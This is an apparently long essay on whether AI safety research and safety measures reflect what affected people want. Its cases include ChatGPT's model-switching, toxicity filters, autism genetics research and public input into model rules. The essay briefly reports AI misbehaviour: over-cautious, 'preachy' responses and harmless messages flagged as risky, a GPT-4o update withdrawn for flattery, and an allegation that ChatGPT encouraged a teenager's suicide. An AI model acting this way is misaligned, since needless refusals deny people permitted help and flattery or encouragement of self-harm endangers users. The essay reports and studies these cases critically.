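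Technical researchers had a weaker preference for methods with human participants than researchers who study AI in its social setting. Respondents rated methods with and without human participants for studying four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction. For a serious risk that already exists, Bo and colleagues estimate that researchers who study AI in its social setting rated methods with participants 0.74 points higher than those without. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. Technical researchers would therefore rate the two kinds of methods almost equally for a serious future risk such as extinction (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09). That seems defensible, since researchers cannot study extinction directly in a trial.

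The main obstacles to studies with people were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and damage to their careers only 0.9. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to drop a study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. At those prices, a laboratory could publish 300 computational papers for the cost of one study with people, so judging laboratories by how much they publish encourages them to avoid such studies.

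For some junior researchers, the obstacle was a supervisor. Mentors pass on their taste in research problems, including its limits. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "woman" research.

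Bo and colleagues' sample probably overstates the field's sympathy for human research. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. About 71% of respondents worked in universities, and few worked in industry. Some interviewees criticised existing human studies as badly designed, and Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add participants for show.

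Studying people is also different from letting them choose what to study. A researcher could recruit 5,000 people to test whether flattering chatbots make users more stubborn without asking any of them whether flattery is what bothers them about chatbots. More research with human participants would give safety researchers better evidence about harm, but the participants would have no more say over the research question than the deaf people who tried on the first sign-language gloves.

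### Which risks worry experts most?

If safety researchers agreed about the most important risks, it might matter less that they rarely ask others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for such agreement in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and answered up to three rounds of questions in late 2025.

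The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that governments and companies took no new measures. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks scored highest, at 3.49 each, followed by the concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Financial losses alone could count as catastrophic, so a high probability does not necessarily mean that the experts expected mass death.

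The experts agreed much less when each named the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was named by only 27%, about twice the 12.5% expected from random choices. Only people with expertise in a risk rated its severity, whereas everyone could choose from the full list of concerns, and the two rankings differ. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among the concerns and 20th for severity.

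The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. They placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues note that in other industries, too, the people at risk are often not the people responsible for preventing harm. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash, but engineers and regulators have to prevent it. In those industries, mandatory standards and legal liability give engineers a strong reason to protect the people at risk, whereas Saeri and colleagues consider such mechanisms for AI "nascent or absent".

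The study has two large gaps as a guide to research. Its participants were all specialists in AI risk, 79% of them from Europe or North America, so the public, whom they judged most vulnerable, had no say. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how tractable each risk was, so their ranking does not show a researcher where another year of work would reduce a danger most. For the concentration of power, the most useful work may be in competition policy or labour law, which an interpretability researcher cannot easily take up, though a funder could.

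### Does everyone already agree on the problem?

Safety researchers have a good reply to the complaint that they don't consult their beneficiaries. Not all deaf people wanted a sign-language glove, but practically everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, and researchers don't need a survey to know that. When asked about nearer dangers, the physicist Max Tegmark answered that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

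Basic research can also help people who could not have asked for it, as it did with protease inhibitors for AIDS. Few members of the public today could ask for a way to detect hidden goals inside a neural network, but they will be glad somebody worked on it if AI systems turn out to cause harm because of such goals.

But people can share a goal and still disagree about which problems serve it, as the glove makers and their deaf critics did. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might want researchers to study the inner workings of models, build tools to detect secret training runs, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They might instead want people to stop building more powerful models.

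Some people who share the goal might object to certain safety research. A technique that makes models easier to control can let a company release a more powerful model sooner. Researchers could reasonably reply that the company would have released it anyway, with fewer safeguards. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might not consider faster releases a benefit.

Some goals that nearly everyone shares also conflict. Making an AI reliably follow its operators' instructions reduces the risk that it escapes human control, but it also gives more power to whoever operates it. The Delphi experts rated the concentration of power almost as severe as dangerous capabilities. The right trade-off between these dangers is partly a technical question, but it also depends on what kind of future people want, and safety researchers' preferences about that have no special authority.

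The field's reply is therefore stronger for some problems than for others. A survey of the public would add almost nothing to the technical question of whether a particular method can reveal that a model is lying. But teachers, patients and people who talk to a chatbot every evening know things about overreliance on AI that benchmarks don't record, including when they would rather have the help and accept the dependence. Researchers who work on such problems without asking them risk the same mistake as the engineers who assumed that the white cane needed replacing.

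## Have people rejected AI safety measures meant to protect them?

Some people have rejected such measures, most visibly after OpenAI began switching emotional ChatGPT conversations to a more cautious model in September 2025. It is less clear whether the people who objected were the ones OpenAI was trying to protect. Years earlier, people had similarly refused to follow computer security experts' advice, and one of the experts calculated what following it would cost them.

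### Why computer users ignored security advice

Security experts often said that users chose weak passwords and ignored warnings because they were lazy. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that this was rational, because following the advice would burden users more than the attacks did.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's website to collect passwords. Experts told people to check the web address before logging in. Herley assumed that each of the 180 million American adults online would spend a minute a day doing this. He valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, which made the cost $15.9 billion a year. Phishing cost about $60 million in stolen money and, on his estimate, $96 million in victims' time. The advice would therefore cost about 100 times as much as the crime,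 even if it stopped every attack.

The comparison also works in minutes. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, the average user lost 0.0037 × 600 = 2.2 minutes a year, while checking addresses would take 365. In general, Herley argued, advice does more good than harm only if:

cost of following it < reduction in risk × harm to a victim

Users were responding to the average case rather than the worst case that experts had been describing. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so users had even less to gain.

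The result depends on the assumption of a minute a day. Losses might also have been higher if some people had not already been checking addresses. Herley accepted that most security advice has some benefit, and complained that nobody had good data on how often attacks succeed. Two years later he still called it "unclear" whether strong passwords were worth the effort, according to *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011).

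Some practitioners quickly accepted the argument. Platt (2011), in *Don't Get Me Started*, told fellow programmers that they were at fault for giving instructions they should have known people would not follow. Elissa Redmiles, Michelle Mazurek and John Dickerson tested the idea in 2018 with a simulated bank account that held real money. They told participants the risk of a break-in and how much an extra login step would reduce it. Slightly more than half made the choice that was best for them financially, and people chose better when the risk was higher. Refusing a security measure is therefore often rational, but far from always.

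Official advice has since come to agree with users on some points. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST told websites to stop demanding regular password changes and special characters. Herley thought that reusing a password on several sites added only a minor risk, but this habit of users now looks more dangerous because criminals routinely try leaked passwords on other sites. Google researchers reported in 2017 that about 7% of the passwords leaked from other sites matched the victim's Google password.

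### How ChatGPT began switching models

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and many users loved its warm style. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were written before the switching began, so they show what these users valued but not what they thought of that safety measure.

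Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. On 2 September, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it planned to send conversations showing "acute distress" to a reasoning model, which spends longer working out its answer, even if the user had picked a different model. OpenAI credited more than 90 physicians with contributing to its research on mental health conversations. It did not mention consulting people who had turned to ChatGPT in a crisis, although it later listed "user research" among its methods.

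Users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models before OpenAI explained it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that emotional messages were going to a stricter model that users had identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". One user's tests suggested that harmless personal messages and questions about ChatGPT's persona also triggered the switch. ChatGPT displayed no notice when it switched models.

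Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed in a post that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the system worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

Paying subscribers were especially angry. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the switching off, and that one called the menu of models "basically UI theater". But many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

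In November, OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1, and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical. The Decoder reported that people had set off the switch by complaining about work or describing a fight in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Neurodivergent users (people with conditions such as autism or ADHD) also objected. Some had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and get through the day, and the unpredictable changes made it harder to use. One accused OpenAI of "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who were safe and only wanted to vent.

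### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already adjusted the system by then. In October 2025 it retrained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress and began sending these conversations to it instead of the slower reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes how the company started predicting in January 2026 which accounts belonged to under-18s, to apply stricter safeguards to them. Adults can remove those restrictions by proving their age with an identity document and a photo of their face, IT Brief UK reported.

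OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that some subscribers had preferred the old model (OpenAI, 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, it also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". A March update reduced unnecessary caveats, which OpenAI credited to user feedback. OpenAI has also given ChatGPT short notes on a user's earlier warning signs, for use in rare, high-risk situations, because it found that a later conversation can look harmless without them.

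These changes respond to complaints about tone and blunt restrictions. None of them let adults turn off the routing itself.

### The people the switching was for

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble. Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5's replies with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
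|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% |

Among hundreds of millions of users, these small percentages represent a great many people. The clinicians' ratings are decent evidence that the newer model's replies were better by professional standards, although two clinicians agreed on a reply only 71–77% of the time. The ratings do not show that users were safer afterwards, because a person can feel dismissed by a reply that meets those standards and stop talking.

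One of the bereaved parents is Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died at 29. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. In a 2025 essay for The New York Times, Reiley asked whether the chatbot should have been able to report the danger to someone. Switching models would not alert anyone, because it changes only what ChatGPT writes back. Having employees follow up would also be difficult, because the team that reviews disturbing messages is tiny and cannot keep up with them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

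The most prominent complaint about OpenAI's protections for teenagers is that the company has done too little. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, which has tighter limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) took this as proof that OpenAI could protect adults in the same way and chose not to. Child-safety experts wanted the company to prove that it could be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These are adults' judgements, and teenagers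 might judge the protections differently.

### Why harmless messages set off the switch

Any system that looks for something rare will raise many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 45 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so roughly 22 of every 23 switches would involve someone who was not suicidal. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and compares it to screening for a rare disease. OpenAI also chose to cover emotional topics in general, so some of the switches that annoyed people were probably intentional.

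Even this many false alarms can be worthwhile. Herley's rule led to a clear answer for phishing because a victim lost only about ten hours, but someone who dies by suicide with 40 years left to live loses about 350,000 hours. If switching irritates each user for one minute a year, preventing one death a year among 21 million users would make up for the lost time. OpenAI could therefore be right to keep a measure that most users reasonably dislike.

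This calculation has two weak points. Nobody has shown that the switching prevents any deaths, and it may do some people far more harm than irritating them. If a lonely or suicidal person stops using ChatGPT because its replies suddenly turn cold, and has nobody else to talk to, the measure could cause a death instead of preventing one.

### Which explanation fits the protests?

Each of the four explanations for rejection has some support here. The "wrong problem" explanation is the weakest, because people do confide suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and the critics mostly complained that OpenAI had mistaken them for people in danger. Their position resembled that of the Deaf adults who had no use for a cochlear implant. But the critics overlap with the people OpenAI was worried about, since some of the critics described themselves as mentally ill and OpenAI's concerns extended to people strongly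 attached to GPT-4o.

There is better support for the view that safety measures address the right problem in the wrong way. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 that made a specific demand, 5,746 (21%) opposed routing, safety filters or similar interference with the model's behaviour. Of these posts, 39% argued that the replacement was not equivalent and 30% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Only 12% appealed to trust or a relationship with GPT-4o.

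Users also asked for more say over which model they used in about 20% of the posts containing demands. The complaints about the missing off switch also suggest that users wanted more control. Some users in the early posts Lai studied had the same grievance, and one called the choice of whom to talk to "a basic right".

It is hard to tell whether the protesters were mistaken about their own interests. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common claim that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They wrote 14 emotional conversations of ten messages each and ran each one five times with each of three OpenAI models. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and the newer GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse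 at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

The crisis scores are a good reason not to let popularity decide which model talks to a child in danger. The empathy result is less convincing. Keeman and Keeman scored the models with their own product, which gave all three such high marks that it may have missed differences people could feel. The scripted users also could not react to what the models wrote. And because the tests bypassed ChatGPT, they did not cover a sudden switch mid-conversation, which people were protesting.

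### What data would settle it?

The online complaints cannot show how common these views are. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet compared its sorting of the demands with that of human readers. The people who ask questions on OpenAI's Reddit page are unusually keen users, and The Decoder points out that most people never choose a model.

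OpenAI's own figure has the opposite bias, toward understating demand for GPT-4o. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still picked the model on a given day, but most users had no access to it, and those who did could be switched to another model. Some may have stopped picking GPT-4o because of the switching.

OpenAI could learn much more from its own records and a few experiments. If its detector gives each message a score, people whose messages score just above the threshold for switching should be very similar to those whose messages score just below it. Comparing the two groups' well-being a month later would show how switching affects people near the threshold, without withdrawing protection from anyone in obvious danger. Deaths are too rare to measure this way, but OpenAI could ask whether people had sought help, felt worse or stopped confiding in anyone.

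In a second experiment, OpenAI could tell a random group of low-risk adults about each switch and let them reverse it. If they complained less but mostly left the switch alone, the main problem was their lack of control. If they usually reversed it and were no worse off, switching was wrong for them. If they reversed it and then did worse than people without the option, they were mistaken about their own interests. To find a better problem to work on, OpenAI would still have to ask people who have been through a crisis, and families such as Reiley's, what they wish had happened.

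### Toxicity filters that suppressed minority speech

People can only reject a safety measure they know about. Around 2020, researchers developed several ways to stop language models from producing insults and hate speech. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested these methods on text in different dialects and text that mentioned different social groups. It used automatic measures and human raters to assess the quality of the models' writing, and found that the methods made the models worse at handling African American English and mentions of minority identities.

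Xu and colleagues traced the failure to misleading patterns in the training data. If many of the comments containing the word "gay" in a dataset are abusive, a filter can learn to treat the word itself as a warning sign, and it will then suppress a gay person's description of their own life. Dialect causes a similar error. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When they told human labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers were less likely to call it offensive. Asking speakers of the dialect to help label the data might have exposed the mistake early.

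A team at DeepMind reported a similar loss of minority dialects later in 2021, so this is good evidence about the methods of that time. It is weaker evidence about current models, which are far more capable and learn what to avoid mostly from human or AI feedback. The newer training has not removed the problem entirely. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when nobody mentioned race. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but did not remove this hidden prejudice. Several papers in the audit of safety research also describe harm to these speakers from more recent safety techniques.

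None of these studies measured whether people rejected safety measures. When a filter handles someone's dialect badly, that person sees only a poor answer and has no reason to suspect that a safety measure caused it. A lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that a measure is harmless.

### Explanations that people trusted too much

A popular safety measure can also fail to protect people. Explanation tools show which words or facts influenced an AI's answer, partly so that users can catch its mistakes. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

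Experts can make the same mistake. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In experiments with 3,800 people, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a simple model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

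Controlled experiments on different tasks provide fairly strong evidence that explanations can mislead. But most participants did short online tasks with little at stake, and explanations do not always mislead. When Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced overreliance if they made a hard answer much quicker to check. This suggests that researchers could more usefully study how to make an AI's mistakes easy to spot.

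People's preferences may not show which safety measures protect them best. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made 199 participants think before relying on an AI, such as by having them make their own decision before seeing its suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. A company choosing among the designs by user satisfaction would have picked a less protective one.

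## Who can speak for people who disagree, or who cannot be asked?

Asking beneficiaries what they want is easiest when they can answer and mostly agree. Autistic people who were asked about a British genetics study disagreed with each other. A Pennsylvania county that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment has no record of consulting those families. Nobody can interview everyone AI will affect, and people not yet born cannot answer. In such cases, someone has to decide whose views count or find a proxy, meaning a person, body or model that represents the beneficiaries.

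### How Spectrum 10K divided the people it was for

On 24 August 2021 the Autism Research Centre at the University of Cambridge launched Spectrum 10K, which planned to collect DNA and health information from 10,000 autistic people and their families. The medical research charity Wellcome was funding it with about £3 million. Simon Baron-Cohen, who led the study, hoped it would explain why autistic people more often have conditions such as epilepsy and gut problems, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Autism Genetics Project Paused Amid Backlash*.

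Within a week thousands of people had signed up, and others had begun to organise a boycott. Critics mainly feared that other scientists would use the results to develop a prenatal test, and that parents would then use it to abort autistic fetuses. Many also distrusted Baron-Cohen because of his earlier theories, which they took to mean that autistic people lack empathy. The publicity made matters worse by emphasising health and wellbeing, while the grant proposal's primary objective was "to accelerate gene-discovery, genetic stratification, and biomarker identification" (Buckle 2025, *Spectrum 10K Consultation*). Autistica, a charity that had endorsed the study, withdrew its support and admitted that it had not "got the balance right". The team stopped recruiting on 10 September, 17 days after the launch.

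Before the launch, the team had consulted about a dozen autistic people and family members, which Baron-Cohen says was standard practice. It had invited parents, psychologists and someone from an autism charity to represent autistic children, according to Hopkins Van Mil (2023), the agency that later ran a much larger consultation. If one autistic person in ten holds a view, a randomly chosen panel of 12 autistic people has a 28% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9¹² = 0.28). Real panels probably do worse, because people who distrust a research team seldom volunteer to advise it.

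Ethical review did not make up for this. In *Spectrum 10K, how the HRA manages your feedback* (2021), Britain's Health Research Authority upheld the study's approval but conceded that the ethics committee could have considered some of the critics' concerns in its first review.

The agency, the study team and Leneh Buckle, an autistic researcher, led the larger consultation. Hopkins Van Mil's *Publication of the Spectrum 10K Consultation Phase 2 report* (2022) says that 111 people, 85% of them autistic, helped design the consultation. The survey that followed drew 531 responses: 358 from people who identified as autistic, 51 from people who thought they might be, and 122 from relatives and carers.

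Most respondents thought the study could be improved. Relatives and carers tended to be more favourable, but Buckle found every view in every group. One respondent called the study "beyond saving", and another complained about its "pandering to these shouty people". Some autistic respondents said they loved being autistic. Another said that autism had made life extremely difficult and added, "I'd like it gone or at least softened."

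They also disagreed about adults who cannot give informed consent. The original plan allowed a relative or carer to consent for them. Supporters argued that leaving these adults out would make the results useless for the people who might gain most. An autistic person who cares for such an adult replied that they would never enrol someone in a study on those terms unless it could save or greatly improve that person's life.

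Respondents had a good deal of influence over the design. Buckle recommended letting participants keep their medical records private, and giving autistic members a majority or a veto on the committee that would decide who could use the data. But the consultation's purpose was to improve the study, so the report recorded demands to stop it before turning to suggestions for changing it. One respondent pointed out that Wellcome's funding terms required a genetic element. So two years after the launch, hundreds of people could influence how the study was done, but not whether it would be genetic.

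### Why the study closed

The team closed Spectrum 10K on 30 January 2025, and the two sides explain the closure differently. The Autism Research Centre's *Spectrum 10K* (2025) says that other large health and genetic databases had become available during the pause, so the team no longer needed to collect new DNA. In the centre's *What the Spectrum 10K Consultation Taught Us*, Baron-Cohen adds that the team had been planning to relaunch in 2024 and had explored making DNA samples optional.

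Campaigners called the closure of Spectrum 10K a victory. The activist who started the hashtag against the study wrote in Autistic Ltd's *Closing Spectrum 10K* that keeping 10,000 autistic people's DNA from "being owned by others" was an amazing feat. In *Regret Is Not Retraction*, Chloe Farahar, who helped organise the boycott, describes the closure as the end of a two-year fight (Farahar, 2026).

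Both accounts can be true. Without the protest, the team would have been recruiting for more than three years by January 2025 and might have collected most of the DNA. The protest delayed the team, which gave the other databases time to grow. It is harder to say whether the team would have relaunched despite continued opposition if those databases had not existed.

The campaign was less successful at changing the research question. The centre still intends to study autism and health from a genetic perspective, using DNA that others have collected. A reader commenting on Autistic Ltd's post saw this as a reason not to celebrate yet. However, the centre's proposed follow-up studies, on topics including the health of autistic women and the effects of late diagnosis, are closer to what respondents supported.

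Baron-Cohen attributes the conflict to a misunderstanding of his team's intentions. He is partly right, because some critics wrongly believed that the study was commercially motivated. But a better explanation of the team's intentions would not have answered other critics, who believed the team but feared what later researchers might do with the published results.

### Who speaks for autistic people who do not speak?

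Most of the boycott's organisers could write, campaign and read a grant proposal. *What do parents of nonverbal and minimally verbal autistic children think about...* (Asbury, Toseeb and Barrow, 2024) reports the views of a different group, 20 parents of children aged 4 to 11 who spoke little or not at all. Many were willing for their child to take part in genetic research, provided it did not aim to cure or eradicate autism. Several wanted the research to investigate why some autistic children do not speak. The parents felt that the dominant voices in the autism community represented neither them nor their children.

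*Five interdisciplinary tensions and opportunities in neurodiversity research* cites these interviews as evidence that researchers hear some views out of proportion. That seems likely, but interviews with 20 parents who answered an advertisement cannot show what most such parents think.

*A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals* (Fajutrao Falk, Hellquist and Tammimies, 2026) reports a larger Swedish survey, which 871 parents and 213 autistic people answered in late 2020, before Spectrum 10K began.

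| | Autistic people | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about genetic research "to a very large extent" | 33% | 47% |
| Worried about misuse, to a large or very large extent | 61% | 67% |
| Willing to take part, or to let their child take part | 70% | 68% |

The survey asked parents specifically about selection against autistic fetuses, so the middle row does not compare the groups exactly. Of the autistic group, 70% were willing to give a DNA sample and 61% were worried, so at least 31% were both. A person can share the campaigners' fears and still give a sample, and counting petition signatures and volunteers separately can hide this overlap.

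But the survey reached hardly any of the people Asbury and colleagues were concerned about. Fewer than five of the 213 autistic respondents had an intellectual disability. A Dutch survey, *Exploring community perspectives on autism genetics research*, did include legal representatives of autistic adults, but it drew on people who had already volunteered for autism research, so it may have missed sceptics.

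Campaigners and parents are both proxies for a child who does not speak. Autistic campaigners know what it is like to be autistic, though perhaps not what it is like to be unable to tell anyone about a stomach ache. Parents know what upsets their own child but may mistake their own exhaustion for the child's suffering. Neither group has an obvious right to overrule the other. Some of the people concerned can also answer for themselves if researchers make it possible. Buckle notes that many non-speaking people communicate in writing or pictures, and 74 of the 531 responses to the consultation came through a simplified-language version.

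Funders end up choosing between these groups, whether or not they mean to. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Private initiative invests $450 million in autism research* described a programme that focuses on developing treatments and on "profound autism", a label for autistic people with very high support needs. The programme's budget is more than 100 times that of Spectrum 10K. Many respondents to the Cambridge consultation objected to the label "profound autism", but some parents would probably welcome the money.

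Baron-Cohen will also lead a new autism centre, funded by a £26 million gift. The University of Cambridge (2026) says the centre will work "in partnership with the autistic community". Farahar asks whether autistic people will have the power to reject its research aims, or whether the centre will consult them "after the cheque has cleared".

### When service providers count as "the community"

The autistic people who disagreed about Spectrum 10K at least took part in the argument, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, professionals seem to have taken the place of the people a new system would affect most. Since August 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families when someone calls its child-welfare hotline. The score is meant to help staff decide whether to investigate.

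In its published FAQ, Allegheny County says that "community engagement has been a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, looked at who that community included by analysing 22 documents, eight of them from Allegheny, about three American public-sector systems. An evaluation of the county's process lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

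The substitution affected what people discussed. According to the evaluation, participants asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters assured them it used only data the county already had. In workshops held by other researchers, affected families had objected to a system that treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection, even to reject it. The county's ethical review asked mainly whether the tool was accurate. A family that needed help with rent might have wanted the county to work on a different problem.

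Pandey and Saxena interviewed nobody, so they could have missed a parent who spoke at one of the meetings but was left out of the record. That would be only a little better than no parent speaking, because officials who later relied on the record would not know that one had.

Professionals can still be useful proxies. Pandey and Saxena cite a study that compared the tool's recommendations with hotline staff's decisions. Following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and staff judgement reduced it to nine. The staff evidently knew something that the tool did not take into account. But they also work for the agency that wanted the tool, and the county will not investigate them if the tool is wrong. Recording them as "the community" hides this difference from anyone who has to decide how much weight to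 give their views.

Including the right people does not ensure that they have any influence. In Detroit, residents told the city council in 2020 that police facial recognition was racially biased, but the council renewed the contract. Oakland, California, has a stronger rule. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents the commission had requested.

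### What the public has been able to decide about AI

No list of stakeholders could cover everyone affected by a widely used AI model. Organisers therefore usually recruit a sample of the public and either survey them or give them time to learn about the subject and discuss it.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. In the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used an online platform to propose rules or vote on other people's, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The software grouped voters with similar opinions. The team kept the statements that had strong support across the groups and edited them into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model to judge its own answers.

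About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The team trained one small model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this project about respecting disability rights.

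The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But participants could choose only how a chatbot should answer, not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one or which dangers its safety researchers should study. Anthropic also decided which of the participants' principles to use in its products. OpenAI kept the same control in 2025, when it had about 1,000 people in several countries judge model responses and compared their views with its own rules. It adopted some of the resulting proposals and declined others.

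Keeping only widely supported statements also removes the disagreements. Suppose 90 people mildly like a rule and rate it +1, while ten people whom it harms rate it −5. The average is (90 − 50) / 100 = +0.4, so the rule passes. Requiring agreement across groups helps if the ten form their own group, but not if the software places them in a larger one. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI training in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They say developers often average people's preferences, or discard examples on which people disagree, which teaches models a consensus that does not exist. They would prefer models to recognise such conflicts and represent the different positions. Representing the different positions would have suited the responses to Spectrum 10K, because an average of "stop immediately" and "restart immediately" would have described almost nobody's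 view.

Smaller panels can go into more depth. In 2019, researchers at the University of Manchester and their partners convened two citizens' juries, each with 18 members who spent five days considering when an AI system should be less accurate so that it can explain its decisions. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important for recruitment and criminal justice.

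The organisers had chosen the question, so the jurors too were only answering it. Their answers are still useful for choosing problems. These jurors would have suggested that a researcher who develops explanation methods start with job applications rather than medicine, which might have seemed the obvious place to apply them. Thirty-six people are too few to settle the matter, but they had heard from experts on both sides, unlike respondents to an ordinary opinion poll.

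The Netherlands went further in 2015, when it invited anyone to submit questions for a national research agenda, one of the few cases in which a whole country could propose research problems. Scientists, organisations and members of the public sent in about 11,700 questions. Panels of scientists merged these into 140 broad questions, an average of about 84 submissions each. Merging on that scale gave the scientists a great deal of freedom to decide what people had meant.

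### Can language models stand in for people?

Public panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried asking language models to answer as particular kinds of people would. Human proxies are a useful comparison because they are not very accurate either. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients' relatives or other chosen representatives guessed what treatment the patient would want. These proxies were right 68% of the time.

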